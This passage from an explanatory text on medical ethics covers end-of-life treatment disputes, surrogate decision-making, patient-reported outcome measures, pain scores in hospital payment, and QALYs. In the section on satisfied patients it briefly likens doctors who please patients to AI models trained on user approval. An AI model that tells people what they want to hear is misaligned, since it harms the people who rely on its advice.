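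More recent English decisions have given those wishes more weight. *Selecting Treatment Options and Choosing Between them* discusses a woman in a vegetative state whose doctors thought further treatment was against her interests. Her injury was only two months old, so nobody could yet call her condition permanent. The judge ordered the doctors to continue treatment because her Catholic faith was central to her life and the evidence suggested she would want to live. He acknowledged that the order placed a huge burden on the staff.

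### The argument over futility

Doctors agree that they need not offer treatment that cannot work, such as an antibiotic for a virus. Wanglie's respirator did work in that it kept her alive, but her doctors called it inappropriate because they thought staying alive in that condition did her no good.

The Center for Practical Bioethics' *The Case of Helga Wanglie* reprints essays on both sides. Michael Rie, an intensive care doctor, argued that the right to refuse treatment is a right to be left alone and does not entitle anyone to demand treatment from an unwilling doctor. He held that doctors are moral agents and should be able to withdraw from care they consider pointless. James Drane and John Coulehan defined a futile treatment as one that may affect the body but cannot benefit the patient. In their view, patients may choose among medically reasonable options, and doctors have a duty not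 to offer any others.

The philosopher Felicia Ackerman objected that doctors have no special expertise in which lives are worth prolonging. A meteorologist can forecast rain, she wrote, but has no professional knowledge of whether a destination is worth a long drive in the rain. The ethicists Robert Veatch and Carol Mason Spicer added that Quinlan's doctors had considered her respirator beneficial, but the court let her father overrule them. They asked why, if a family can overrule doctors who see a benefit, doctors should have the last word when they see none.

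Veatch and Spicer accepted Rie's point that autonomy alone does not create a right to treatment. They based that right instead on the monopoly that society gives doctors over life-prolonging technology. In return, they argued, a doctor who is already caring for a patient and is competent to give such treatment should provide it if the patient or family wants it, the funding is fair, and no colleague will take over. They would let insurers exclude permanent unconsciousness from cover if subscribers agreed. If treatment seemed to hurt a patient who could not consent, they wanted doctors to ask a judge to stop it.

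Their argument is persuasive in Wanglie's case, since she could not feel the respirator and her insurers were willing to pay. It gives less support to Charlie Gard's parents, because he may have been in pain and the proposed therapy was very unlikely to help. It also shows that calling a treatment "futile" can hide a value judgment, but a value judgment can still be a good reason to refuse treatment, as when a doctor declines to prolong a child's pain.

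### Leaving the decision to a procedure

In 1999 Texas tried to settle these disputes through its Advance Directives Act. If a doctor refused a family's request for life-sustaining treatment, a hospital committee reviewed the case. If the committee agreed with the doctor, the hospital had to continue treatment for ten days while the family looked for another hospital. After that, staff could stop treatment without legal liability. Supporters liked that the process had a definite end. Critics objected that the hospital appointed the committee that judged its own doctors, and that ten days was too short to arrange a transfer.

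The case of Tinslee Lewis, a baby with severe heart and lung disease, strengthened those objections. Her hospital in Fort Worth invoked the process in 2019, when she was nine months old. Her mother went to court, and judges stopped the hospital from withdrawing treatment. Lewis went home in April 2022. Under the original timetable she would probably have died in 2019, though her survival does not show that the treatment she received in the meantime was painless or worthwhile.

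Under changes Texas made to the law in 2023, families get seven days' notice of the committee meeting, up from 48 hours, and 25 days to find another hospital. The process no longer applies to patients who can make and communicate their own decisions. Hospitals must sometimes perform an operation that a patient needs in order to be transferred, such as inserting a breathing tube through the neck.

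The committee is also not allowed to judge a patient's quality of life. It can still consider whether treatment would prolong dying, cause severe pain that outweighs the benefit, or depart from the prevailing standard of care. Judgments about quality of life could still affect the decision through that standard, because doctors' views about quality of life help to form it.

Five professional societies for intensive care proposed a similar process in 2015, with a second medical opinion, a committee review, an attempt to transfer the patient and a chance to appeal to a court. They advised doctors to say "futile" only when treatment cannot achieve its physical purpose, and to call the disputed cases "potentially inappropriate". The new term at least makes it clearer that the disagreement is about values.

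### The case for continued life

Disability-rights groups have good reason to distrust other people's judgments about whose life is worth prolonging. Francis quotes an earlier judge, Lord Donaldson, who observed that severely disabled people find a quality of life rewarding that others might consider intolerable. If non-disabled doctors and relatives consistently underestimate the quality of such lives, they will end some that the patients would have wanted to continue. Patients who cannot speak are least able to correct them. An organisation for people with intellectual disabilities supported Missouri in Cruzan's case.

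Doctors can also be wrong about who is conscious. Ackerman cites Carrie Coons, who doctors had said was in an irreversible vegetative state. She woke after five and a half months, when her family had already obtained a court order to remove her feeding tube. A 2024 study led by Yelena Bodien included 241 people with brain injuries who did not visibly respond to commands. Researchers asked them to imagine actions such as playing tennis. Brain recordings suggested that 60 of them (25%) were following the instructions, so some could presumably hear a discussion about whether to let them die.

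Ackerman argues that letting someone die who wanted a chance of waking is a worse mistake than keeping an unconscious person alive against their wishes. The first takes away all the experiences the person might have had. The second violates the person's values, but they do not experience it. This argument is powerful where recovery is possible, but a patient may be partly conscious and suffering, in which case continued treatment can also do great harm.

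Many religious believers hold that life is a gift from God and keeps its full value regardless of what a person can do or feel. On this view, a judge is wrong to ask whether Wanglie's life was worth prolonging. The legal philosopher John Keown, who defends the sanctity of life, argues that tube feeding is not futile, because it does feed the patient. He also rejects the idea that an unconscious person has no interests, arguing that using such a patient as a sideboard would plainly be against their interests.

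Belief in the sanctity of life does not always require more treatment. Quinlan's bishop supported her father, citing Pope Pius XII's teaching that nobody is obliged to use extraordinary means of preserving life. In 2004 Pope John Paul II taught that food and water, even through a tube, are in principle ordinary care, so many Catholics would judge Cruzan's case differently from Quinlan's. In Cruzan's case, the United States Catholic Conference and the Orthodox Jewish organisation Agudath Israel supported Missouri, while Lutheran and Methodist bodies supported her parents.

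These arguments justify great caution before anyone ends treatment on another person's behalf. They are a weaker reason to override a patient who considered the matter and refused treatment, because doing so would impose a view of life's value that the patient rejected.

### The law in 2026

American adults who can make their own decisions may refuse life support, and every state lets them appoint someone to decide if they lose that ability. If they appoint nobody, most states let close relatives decide, but the Cruzan ruling allows states to require strong evidence of the patient's wishes. In 2024 the federal health department issued a rule against denying treatment because of a belief that a disabled person's life is worth less, though doctors may still refuse treatment for legitimate medical reasons.

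The right to demand treatment is much less settled. Some states let doctors decline care that is ineffective or contrary to accepted standards, but usually require them to continue while the family seeks a transfer. Families can also ask a court for an emergency order. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in 2022 that a Minnesota judge had stopped a hospital from taking Scott Quiner, a patient with COVID-19, off a ventilator after his wife objected. He was transferred to a Texas hospital and died there later that month.

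In England, doctors and relatives who agree that continued treatment is against an adult's best interests can usually stop it without going to court. Disputes still go to a judge. For children, courts still apply the best-interests test used in Charlie Gard's case. Auckland and Goold's *Defining the Limits of Parental Authority* discusses an alternative under which judges would overrule parents only if their choice risked significant harm. This would give parents more freedom but probably wouldn't have changed the result for Charlie, because the Court of Appeal thought the evidence of his suffering would have met the stricter test.

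### How well relatives predict a patient's wishes

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006) pooled 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imagined illnesses, and their substitute decision-makers tried to predict the answers. The substitutes were right 68% of the time. Those whom the patient had chosen did no better, nor did those who had already discussed the subject with the patient. In a randomised trial of 401 older outpatients, Ditto and colleagues (2001) found that giving relatives the patient's written directive did not improve their predictions, even when they discussed it with the patient.

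An accuracy of 68% may be little better than a simple rule would achieve. If 70% of people would refuse a treatment in a particular condition, someone who predicts refusal for everyone will be right 70% of the time. In 2007 Shalowitz and colleagues tested a simple rule, which assumed that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise do not. The rule and the relatives were each right in about 78% of the scenarios.

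Annette Rid and David Wendler (2014) proposed improving on this with a patient preference predictor, a computer program that would estimate an unconscious patient's wishes from how similar people answered a large survey. The program might use age, sex, religion and past illnesses, and its estimate could inform the family's decision or guide doctors when a patient has no family. The program might also relieve some of the strain on relatives. A 2011 review found that at least a third of substitute decision-makers suffered lasting distress, often because they doubted whether they had chosen correctly.

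Some philosophers object that a prediction from group statistics fails to treat the patient as an individual. Suppose 80% of people like Helga Wanglie would refuse a respirator. That figure doesn't reflect her own reasons, and withholding respirators from the whole group would go against the wishes of the other 20%. Defenders of such predictions reply that an unconscious patient is better off with the more accurate guess, and that relatives can correct it with what they know. That reply is good if relatives do correct it, but a tired family may find it hard to challenge a statistical prediction.

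Patients also want more than accuracy. When researchers questioned patients from SUPPORT, the large American study of serious illness, 78% said they would rather have their family and doctor make resuscitation decisions than have their own stated preferences followed. For these patients, letting a program overrule a daughter's mistaken guess would be less faithful to their wishes than following the guess.

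Earp and colleagues (2024) proposed a personalised predictor, a language model trained on a patient's emails, social media posts and medical records. This would partly answer the objection about group statistics. But most people write little about ventilators, and the model could produce a convincing explanation that the patient would never have given. Training on treatment records can also make its predictions wrong, because patients may not have wanted the treatment they received.

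The tests by Shalowitz and colleagues relied on hypothetical questions, and tests of a better predictor would have the same limitation. Researchers could ask patients about their wishes before a risky operation and compare the answers with the predictor's output, but the answers would show only what patients expect to want. Most patients who remain unconscious can never say whether those expectations were right.

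## Measuring what patients report, and what happens when reports become targets

Researchers have spent decades working out how to ask patients about their health. A patient-reported outcome is a patient's own report on their health, without interpretation by a clinician. In cancer trials, these reports have shown benefits that survival figures alone would not have shown. But when American regulators and insurers began to judge hospitals by patients' answers about pain, many doctors feared that the questions would encourage them to overprescribe opioids.

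### From doctors' ratings to patients' answers

Cancer trials used to rely on doctors to judge how patients were coping. In 1949, David Karnofsky and Joseph Burchenal published a scale on which the doctor scores each patient from 0 (dead) to 100 (no symptoms), mainly by how well the patient can work and manage daily life. Doctors still use this scale and a shorter alternative, but a doctor who sees a patient for a few minutes a month can easily miss nausea or exhaustion at home. *Longitudinal Patterns of Symptoms in Patients Undergoing Chemotherapy* cites studies in which clinicians recorded fewer symptoms than patients reported, and rated them as less severe.

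In 1986 the European Organisation for Research and Treatment of Cancer (EORTC) began developing a questionnaire for patients to fill in themselves. The resulting QLQ-C30 has 30 questions about symptoms, mood, daily activities and overall quality of life, and is now one of the most widely used questionnaires in cancer research.

In 2009 the FDA issued guidance on the evidence it wanted before a company could claim on a drug's label that patients felt or functioned better. Companies had to show that their questions covered what mattered to patients with the disease, that patients understood them, and that scores changed when patients' health changed. A broader guide, FDA's *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2025), also covers ratings by clinicians and relatives, and physical tests such as grip strength. Under this guide, companies should start from an aspect of health that matters to patients,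 then show that faulty memory, tiredness from answering too many questions, or differences in language and culture do not distort the score too much.

Even a good questionnaire is of little use if researchers analyse the answers badly. *SISAQOL-IMI consensus-based guidelines to design, analyse, interpret, and present patient-reported outcomes* (Amdal, Falk and colleagues, 2025) reports that reviews have consistently found cancer trials with vague aims and unclear definitions of a meaningful change. This lets investigators choose the most flattering analysis afterwards. Regulators, drug companies, academics and patient groups from 41 organisations therefore agreed on 146 recommendations for cancer trials.

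### Turning answers into a score

The QLQ-C30's fatigue scale uses three questions, which ask whether patients needed to rest, felt weak or were tired during the past week. Patients answer each from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very much). EORTC's scoring manual averages the answers and converts the result to a scale from 0 to 100:

Fatigue score = (average answer − 1) ÷ 3 × 100

Suppose a patient answers 2, 3 and 3. The average is 2.67 and the score is 55.6. A month later the patient answers 2, 2 and 3, so the average is 2.33 and the score is 44.4. A higher score means worse fatigue. For scales that measure abilities, such as physical functioning, the manual reverses the calculation so that a higher score is better.

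Researchers tested an early version of the questionnaire on 305 people with inoperable lung cancer in 13 countries, before treatment and once during it. Most patients needed no help and finished in about 11 minutes, according to *The European Organization for Research and Treatment of Cancer QLQ-C30* (1993).

The researchers first checked reliability, meaning here whether a patient answered the questions within a scale consistently. They measured it with Cronbach's alpha and wanted a value of at least 0.70. If a scale has k questions with similar spreads of answers and an average correlation of r between questions, alpha is roughly kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r). A scale with five questions reaches 0.70 when the average correlation is 0.32, but a scale with two needs 0.54. Role functioning, which covers work and household activities, had two questions and was the only multi-question scale that fell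 short. EORTC later revised it.

Validity, or whether a scale measures what it is supposed to, is harder to establish because symptoms such as fatigue have no blood test to check patients' answers against. The researchers looked for patterns that a valid questionnaire should produce. The scales were moderately correlated, which suggested that they measured different parts of quality of life. Patients scored worse on most scales if they had lost weight, had more side effects or if their doctors judged them less able to function. When doctors' ratings of a patient changed during treatment, several of the patient's own scores moved in the same direction.

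Patients' answers are meant to improve on doctors' ratings, but the two should still broadly agree. A fatigue scale that could not distinguish bedridden patients from those still at work would be useless. Broad agreement is therefore reassuring, but it does not show that the questionnaire accurately measures the problems doctors miss or covers everything a patient cares about.

### How large a difference matters

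A large trial can detect a difference in scores that no patient would notice. Researchers therefore estimate a minimal important difference, the smallest difference that patients would consider meaningful. Osoba and colleagues (1998) asked cancer patients who had completed the QLQ-C30 more than once how much they thought they had changed. Among patients who said they were "a little" better or worse, scores had typically changed by 5 to 10 points. EORTC still gives this range as a general guide, but notes that it may be too simple because the right threshold can depend on the scale, the disease and whether patients are getting better or worse.

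EORTC also warns against applying thresholds meant for groups to individuals. In the example above, the patient changed one answer by one step, and the fatigue score fell by 11.1 points. That is the smallest change the scale allows, so no patient's fatigue score can improve by 5 or 10 points, and a single careless answer can look like an important change.

An average can also hide a benefit to some patients. If a treatment helps a quarter of patients improve by one step and does nothing for the rest, the average improves by only 2.8 points. It is therefore useful to report, along with the average, how many patients improved or worsened by a set amount.

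### Reporting symptoms during chemotherapy

Patients' reports can also guide their treatment. In *Symptom Monitoring With Patient-Reported Outcomes During Routine Cancer Treatment*, Basch, Deal and colleagues (2015) tested this in 766 people having chemotherapy for advanced cancer at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. They randomly assigned 441 patients to report 12 common symptoms by computer and 325 to usual care, in which patients discussed symptoms at appointments and could telephone in between.

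Patients graded each symptom from 0 (absent) to 4 (disabling). If a symptom reached grade 3 or worsened by two grades, the system emailed a nurse. Doctors and nurses also received a printed summary at each visit, but the investigators did not tell them how to respond. Patients who regularly used a computer and email got weekly reminders to report from home, while the others reported only at the clinic.

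The investigators measured quality of life with the EQ-5D, a five-question survey that they scored out of 100. After six months, the average score had fallen by 1.4 points in the reporting group and 7.1 in the usual-care group. The 5.7-point difference was just short of the 6 points usually considered meaningful, but 21% of the reporting group had improved by at least 6 points, compared with 11% of the usual-care group. Within a year, 34% of the reporting group had visited the emergency room, compared with 41% of the usual-care group. At one year, 75% of the reporting group were alive, compared with 69% of the usual-care group.

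Nurses responded to most alerts by giving advice over the phone, but they called the reporting group no more often overall than the other group (12.8 calls per patient compared with 12.9). The alerts may have helped them call when patients most needed it. The reporting group also stayed on chemotherapy about two months longer on average, perhaps because staff dealt with side effects sooner.

The benefit may not have depended on weekly reporting from home. Among patients without computer experience, 34% of those who reported symptoms only at the clinic visited the emergency room, compared with 56% of those on usual care. Among patients with computer experience, the figures were 34% and 36%. Basch and colleagues suggest that the less experienced patients, who were older and frailer, may have found it harder to raise symptoms without being prompted. This is plausible, though only 72 of these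 patients were in the usual-care group.

The survival result looked even better with longer follow-up. Basch, Deal and colleagues (2017) reported a median survival of 31.2 months with symptom reporting and 26.0 months with usual care in *Overall Survival Results of a Trial Assessing Patient-Reported Outcomes for Symptom Monitoring*. Few cancer drugs add five months, but the trial took place at only one hospital, and the investigators had not planned the survival analysis when they designed it.

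### Did a larger trial get the same results?

PRO-TECT tested symptom reporting in 1,191 people with metastatic cancer at 52 US community cancer practices. Investigators randomly assigned whole practices, so staff did not have to handle alerts for some patients and not others. Patients in the reporting group completed a weekly survey online or by automated telephone call for up to a year. This time survival was the main outcome.

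Basch, Schrag and colleagues published quality-of-life results in *Effect of Electronic Symptom Monitoring on Patient-Reported Outcomes* (2022) and the final results in *Symptom monitoring with electronic patient-reported outcomes during cancer treatment* (2025).

| Outcome | New York trial | PRO-TECT | Reproduced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of life | 5.7 points better at six months (EQ-5D) | 2.4 points better at three months (QLQ-C30) | Yes, though the scales differ |
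| Emergency visits | 34% of patients within a year, compared with 41% | 1.02 visits per patient within a year, compared with 1.30 | Yes |
| Hazard ratio for death (95% interval) | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.99) | 0.99 (0.83 to 1.17) | No |

An average gain of 2.4 points is small, and researchers had not agreed on a minimal important difference for that score. Physical function improved by 2.5 points, near the bottom of the 2-to-7-point range considered important. But the final results suggest that the benefit was worthwhile. Physical function took a median of 12.6 months to deteriorate in the reporting group, compared with 8.5 months on usual care. Patients also completed 91.5% of their weekly surveys, which suggests that most did not find them too much trouble.

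PRO-TECT's confidence interval for survival only just includes the benefit found in New York. A simple pooling of the two trials gives a hazard ratio of about 0.91 (interval 0.80 to 1.02), so symptom reporting may lengthen life slightly or not at all. *Longitudinal Patterns of Symptoms in Patients Undergoing Chemotherapy* (2026) overstates the evidence by still listing longer survival among the benefits of remote monitoring.

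In 2025 Basch and colleagues recommended that future trials focus on symptoms, function and emergency visits instead of mortality. Patients value these outcomes, and a treatment can be worthwhile without prolonging life. But they had chosen survival as the main outcome of their own trial, and recommended the change only after finding no difference in survival.

### When the sickest patients stop answering

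In the New York trial, 230 patients (30%) died or stopped cancer treatment before completing a second quality-of-life questionnaire. The main comparison included only 457 of the 766 patients. Basch and colleagues repeated the comparison under several assumptions about the missing scores, including a score of zero for patients who had died, and got similar results. That is reassuring, but we still can't know what the missing patients would have answered.

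Missing answers can make a useless treatment look helpful or harmful. Suppose 80 of 100 patients would score 70 for quality of life and the other 20, who are very ill, would score 30. The true average is 62, but if none of the very ill patients answer, the reported average is 70. If nurses persuade everyone in an identical group to answer, that group will seem eight points worse off, although its patients feel the same.

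EORTC recommends keeping missing data to a minimum and records why each questionnaire is missing, since a patient who felt too ill to answer is very different from one whom staff forgot to ask. Knowing the reasons helps investigators choose sensible assumptions about the missing answers.

The German PRO B trial shows how hard the problem is to avoid. Karsten, Gebert and colleagues (2026), in *Electronic Patient-Reported Outcome Monitoring With Alert-Based Interventions in Metastatic Breast Cancer*, compared weekly symptom reporting with usual care in 909 women. At six months, the reporting group returned 89% of its questionnaires and the usual-care group returned 74%, and patients in poorer condition were more likely to drop out. The death rate was also lower with symptom reporting (hazard ratio 0.72, interval 0.52 to 0.99). But the investigators lost contact with 26.7% of the usual-care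 group and 14.3% of the reporting group, and did not check national death records, so they rightly treated the result as exploratory.

### Knowing which treatment you are getting

Patients in all three trials could tell whether they were reporting symptoms regularly. Patients who know they are getting extra attention may feel more hopeful or give more positive answers to the people providing it.

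Something like this may have happened in PRO B even before the monitoring began. Patients completed their first questionnaire after being randomly assigned, and some may have worked out which group they were in. The reporting group already had less fatigue, by 2.7 points on a scale where the general population averages 50. After six months the difference was 5.4 points, above the 3.3 that the investigators considered important. They adjusted for the first scores, but if those answers were already biased, later ones could have been too. Overall quality of life differed by only 0.8 points.

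Researchers disagree about how much knowing which treatment they received generally biases patients' reports. Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2014) examined trials that randomly assigned some patients to know their treatment and others not to. Patients who knew exaggerated the benefit by about 0.56 standard deviations on average, but many of the trials tested acupuncture, where expectations may be especially powerful. A larger study by Moustgaard and colleagues (2020) compared trials with and without blinded patients and found no average difference in results.

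The quality-of-life benefit in the New York trial was about 0.37 standard deviations, small enough that biased answers could in principle explain it. Biased answers are less likely to explain the drop in emergency visits in both that trial and PRO-TECT, because a patient's mood may affect the decision to go to an emergency room, but less directly than it affects an answer about mood.

### When illness changes a patient's standards

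A patient who calls their fatigue "moderate" before chemotherapy and again six months later may not mean the same thing both times. Psychologists call this response shift. In an influential account, Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz (1999) distinguished changes in a person's internal standards, values, and definition of quality of life.

Researchers often test for a change in standards by asking patients after treatment to rate how they were at the start. Suppose a patient's fatigue score is 44 both before and after treatment, but the patient now thinks the starting score should have been 22. By the patient's present standards, fatigue has become much worse, but the unchanged scores don't show it. The patient may also be misremembering how they felt at the start. When Schwartz and colleagues (2006) pooled 19 studies, the shifts were mostly small. The largest, for fatigue and overall quality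 of life, were about 0.3 standard deviations, which is still close to the whole benefit in the New York trial.

Random assignment helps if patients' standards shift equally in both groups, but some treatments may change those standards directly. Counselling might help people accept their limitations, and weekly questions about symptoms might make them notice more of them.

It is also debatable whether all response shift is an error. Someone who can no longer run but has come to enjoy painting may rate their life as highly as before, and may be right. But if the same person reports less pain only because they have forgotten what comfort felt like, the improved score is misleading. Investigators cannot tell these cases apart by scores alone, so they sometimes interview patients as well.

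### Pain as the fifth vital sign

In the trials of symptom reporting, nobody gained or lost money based on patients' answers. Pain scores, however, became part of routine hospital inspections and were later used in setting hospital payments.

In 1995 James Campbell, president of the American Pain Society, argued that staff would treat pain better if they checked it as conscientiously as the four vital signs (pulse, blood pressure, temperature and breathing rate). The SUPPORT study had just found that many seriously ill patients died in considerable pain. The Veterans Health Administration adopted pain as "the 5th vital sign" in 1999 and told staff to ask patients to rate it from 0 to 10. In 2001 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, began requiring them to assess pain in all patients. Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, helped fund the commission's educational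 programmes on pain.

Recording pain scores did not necessarily improve care. Mularski and colleagues (2006) compared 300 visits to a veterans' clinic before the policy with 300 afterwards and found no improvement in how doctors managed pain. Among 79 patients who reported substantial pain, about half received no new treatment for it at that visit.

Treating patients according to their pain scores could be dangerous. Vila and colleagues (2005) studied a cancer hospital that had introduced rules linking treatment to these scores. Patients became more satisfied with their pain control, but cases of dangerous over-sedation from opioids rose from 11.0 to 24.5 per 100,000 days of inpatient care. In nearly all of these cases, staff had recorded a decline in the patient's alertness beforehand. A drowsy patient can still report severe pain, so a nurse who follows the score alone may give another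 dose when it is unsafe. Dangerous over-sedation remained rare, and other changes at the hospital may have contributed to the increase.

### Pain questions and hospital pay

In 2006 Medicare introduced HCAHPS, a national survey of recently discharged patients. Patients who had needed pain medicine reported how often their pain was well controlled and how often staff did everything they could to help. Medicare began publishing the results in 2008. In October 2012 it began using them to adjust hospital payments, counting only the answer "always" in a hospital's favour.

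Little Medicare money depended on patients' answers about pain. In the first year, Medicare withheld 1% of hospitals' basic payments and redistributed it according to performance. Patient experience made up 30% of the score, and pain about a tenth of that. Pain answers accounted for roughly 0.03% of basic payments, or about $30,000 for a hospital that received $100 million. But some hospitals also linked doctors' pay to satisfaction scores, so an individual doctor could face more pressure than Medicare's formula alone created. In Zgierska and colleagues' 2014 survey of 155 doctors, almost half thought that pressure to raise satisfaction scores promoted inappropriate care, including unnecessary opioid prescriptions.

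Studies of actual prescriptions found little connection between opioid prescribing and the survey's pain scores. Jena and colleagues (2016) examined more than 620,000 hospital stays by Medicare patients who had not recently taken opioids. About 15% of the stays were followed by a new opioid prescription within a week of discharge. Hospitals with better pain scores prescribed opioids slightly more often, but the rates for hospitals at the 25th and 75th percentiles differed by less than one percentage point. Lee and colleagues (2017) found no link between opioid prescribing after surgery and pain scores at 47 Michigan hospitals.

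These studies do not fully answer the doctors' complaint. A doctor who believes that opioids will raise a hospital's score may prescribe more of them even if the belief is false. To test whether this happens, researchers would need to compare prescribing by similar doctors with and without the incentive.

The timing also shows that Medicare's payments did not start the opioid crisis. American opioid prescribing had been rising since the 1990s and peaked at about 81 prescriptions per 100 people in 2012, the year the payments began. The earlier campaign to measure pain is a more plausible contributor, but drug marketing and sincere concern about untreated pain grew at the same time, so the campaign's effect is hard to isolate.

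CMS said it knew of no scientific evidence that the questions affected prescribing, but it removed them from the payment formula for the year starting in October 2017 to relieve any possible pressure on doctors. In January 2018 it replaced them in the survey with questions about how often staff had talked with patients about their pain and how to treat it. Critics worried that even these might encourage prescribing, and CMS dropped them starting in October 2019. Dropping the questions was a cautious response to an unproven harm, but it also removed a public check on hospitals that left patients in pain.

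### Satisfied patients and higher mortality

Doctors who give patients whatever they ask for could also harm them, and the same worry applies to AI models trained on user approval. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton et al., 2012) seemed to confirm this fear. It used a national survey in which 51,946 American adults rated their health care and said how well their doctors listened, explained things, showed respect and gave them enough time. The most satisfied quarter spent about 9% more on health care than the least satisfied quarter and were more likely to be admitted to hospital. The researchers could track deaths for some of the participants, over an average of 3.9 years, and found mortality 26% higher in the most satisfied quarter than in the least satisfied (confidence interval 5% to 53%).

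The study cannot show that satisfaction, or the care that produced it, caused any deaths. Seriously ill people see doctors more often and may get more time with them, so illness could raise both satisfaction and mortality. Fenton and colleagues adjusted for reported health and chronic diseases, and the association grew stronger when they excluded the people who seemed sickest. This is evidence against the simplest version of that explanation, but a survey can easily miss how ill someone is.

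The study also did not identify any treatment that had killed satisfied patients. The care bought with 9% more spending would have to be remarkably harmful to raise mortality by 26%. When Xu and colleagues (2015) re-examined data from the same survey, they found that people's ratings often changed from one year to the next and that the link with mortality depended on the method of analysis.

Glickman and colleagues (2010), by contrast, found that hospitals with more satisfied heart attack patients had lower death rates, even after accounting for how closely the hospitals followed treatment guidelines. That study was observational too, and well-run hospitals may be better at both communication and medicine. Neither study tested what happens when doctors are under pressure to raise their scores. A trial could test this by rewarding randomly chosen practices for patient satisfaction and comparing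 their patients' prescriptions, health and survival with those of patients at other practices.

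## Weighing length of life against quality of life

In the 1990s, the heart failure drug vesnarinone improved patients' own reports of their health for a few months but increased their risk of death. Whether such a drug is worth taking depends on how much a person values feeling better compared with living longer. Health economists try to combine length and quality of life in a single number, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). England's health service uses it to decide which medicines to buy, while American law restricts its use.

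### Vesnarinone

In heart failure, the heart pumps too weakly to meet the body's needs, which leaves people breathless and tired. Vesnarinone strengthens the heart's contractions, and at first it looked very promising. In *Effects of vesnarinone on morbidity and mortality in patients with heart failure*, a six-month trial published in 1993, patients taking 60 mg a day had a 62% lower risk of death than those on placebo (95% confidence interval 28% to 80%). Their quality of life also improved more over 12 weeks. However, a dose of 120 mg seemed to increase deaths.

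*A dose-dependent increase in mortality with vesnarinone* (Cohn et al., 1998) reported a much larger trial, which compared two doses with a placebo in 3,833 patients with severe symptoms and a main pumping chamber that pushed out no more than 30% of its blood with each beat. Follow-up averaged 286 days. The count for the 30 mg dose comes from preliminary results in the American College of Cardiology's *Vesnarinone Survival Trial* (2010), so the final number may be slightly higher.

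| Daily dose | Deaths | Quality of life compared with placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 242 of 1,283 (18.9%) | – |
| 30 mg | 266 of 1,275 (20.9%) | Similar trend to 60 mg, but not statistically significant |
| 60 mg | 292 of 1,275 (22.9%) | Better at 8 and 16 weeks |

The 60 mg dose caused about one extra death for every 25 patients. The extra deaths were sudden, and the investigators presumed that disturbed heart rhythms caused them, as in CAST. The first trial's findings had been correct about quality of life in the early months but badly wrong about survival. That trial had lasted only six months and recorded few events. Twenty-six patients on vesnarinone died or got worse, compared with 50 on placebo.

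### Would patients have chosen it?

Cohn and colleagues wrote that the short-term benefit raised questions about what doctors should be trying to achieve in heart failure. One way to answer them is to ask patients. In 2008, Stevenson and colleagues reported on 404 people in hospital with advanced heart failure who were asked whether they would rather live two years in their current health or a shorter time in excellent health. Half would not give up any time, according to NEJM Clinician, but others would give up a great deal. About two-thirds of those willing to trade at first became less willing after they left hospital.

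In a European study of 622 heart failure patients aged 60 or over, 74% would not trade any survival time for better quality of life, Physician's Weekly reports. But in interviews with 100 Dutch patients, 61% gave more weight to quality of life than to length. The results may differ partly because of how the question was asked, since people can sincerely call quality of life their priority and still refuse to give up six months for it. *Living longer or living better*, a 2026 survey of head and neck cancer survivors, found that 53% favoured quality of life and 22% favoured length, but stating that preference does not mean they would agree to die sooner.

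These surveys suggest that most heart failure patients would have refused vesnarinone if they had understood the risk. A substantial minority might have wanted it, and someone too breathless to leave the house could reasonably accept an extra 4% risk of death to feel better. But the American College of Cardiology reports no lasting benefit, so a patient who stayed on the drug might have still faced its dangers after it stopped helping. Doctors could have offered short courses, but nobody had tested whether these were safer.

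The case for letting patients choose is strongest for those close to death, because a few better months may be most of the time they have. Since at least 2022, American guidelines have allowed doctors to consider continuous infusions of related heart-strengthening drugs to relieve symptoms in people with end-stage heart failure who cannot have a transplant or a mechanical pump. That seems a better policy than a complete ban or routine use, provided patients know that the drugs may shorten their lives.

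### How a QALY is calculated

A patient can make this choice alone, but a health service with a limited budget has to compare treatments that do very different things. It can compare them in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), multiplying each year of life by a weight for its quality, where 1 is full health and 0 is death. Ten years at a weight of 0.7 count as 7 QALYs.

The weights often come from time trade-off questions, like the one Stevenson and colleagues used. An interviewer asks a person to choose between a fixed time in some state of health and a shorter time in full health, then varies the shorter time until the person finds the two equally good. If someone values 24 months with heart failure the same as 18 months in full health, the weight for heart failure is 18 ÷ 24, or 0.75. Someone who would not give up any time for better health gets a weight of 1, even if they can barely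 climb the stairs.

Some people would rather die than live in a particular state, so its weight must be below zero. No healthy lifespan is short enough to match ten years in a state worse than death, so the interviewer adds ten healthy years beforehand. If the person is indifferent between that 20-year sequence and 6 years in full health, and w is the state's weight, then 10 + 10w = 6, so w = −0.4. The person would give up four healthy years to avoid ten years in that state. In *Acute and chronic impact of cardiovascular events on health state utilities*, 31 of 200 members of the British public (15.5%) rated an acute stroke as worse than death.

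To score a treatment, researchers subtract the QALYs patients can expect without it from those they can expect with it. Patients in a trial usually complete a short questionnaire such as the EQ-5D instead of a trade-off interview, and researchers look up the weight that a sample of the public gave to that combination of answers.

The timing of the questionnaire can strongly affect a patient's quality-of-life weight. *Trajectory of health-related quality of life during and after hospitalisation* followed 200 Malaysian patients hospitalised with worsening heart failure. Their average weight was 0.15 on admission and rose by 0.51 after a median stay of four days. An economist who used the admission figure to represent a year with heart failure would greatly undervalue that year.

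### A drug that shortens life but improves it

A hypothetical heart failure drug reduces life expectancy from 2 years to 1.6 years but relieves breathlessness. Without it, patients live at an average quality-of-life weight of 0.6, so they can expect 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 QALYs. Their expected QALYs with the drug depend on how highly people rate life on it.

| Weight on the drug | QALYs with the drug | QALYs without it | Difference |
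|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.12 | 1.20 | −0.08 |
| 0.75 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 1.28 | 1.20 | +0.08 |
| 0.85 | 1.36 | 1.20 | +0.16 |

The drug does more good than harm only if the quality-of-life weight for patients taking it is above 0.75. If it costs £2,400 per patient, each QALY gained costs £30,000 at a weight of 0.80 but only £15,000 at 0.85. A change of 0.05 in the weight can therefore change the assessment of the drug from harmful to useful, or halve the estimated cost per QALY. That change is slightly less than the smallest EQ-5D difference that researchers usually consider meaningful to a patient.

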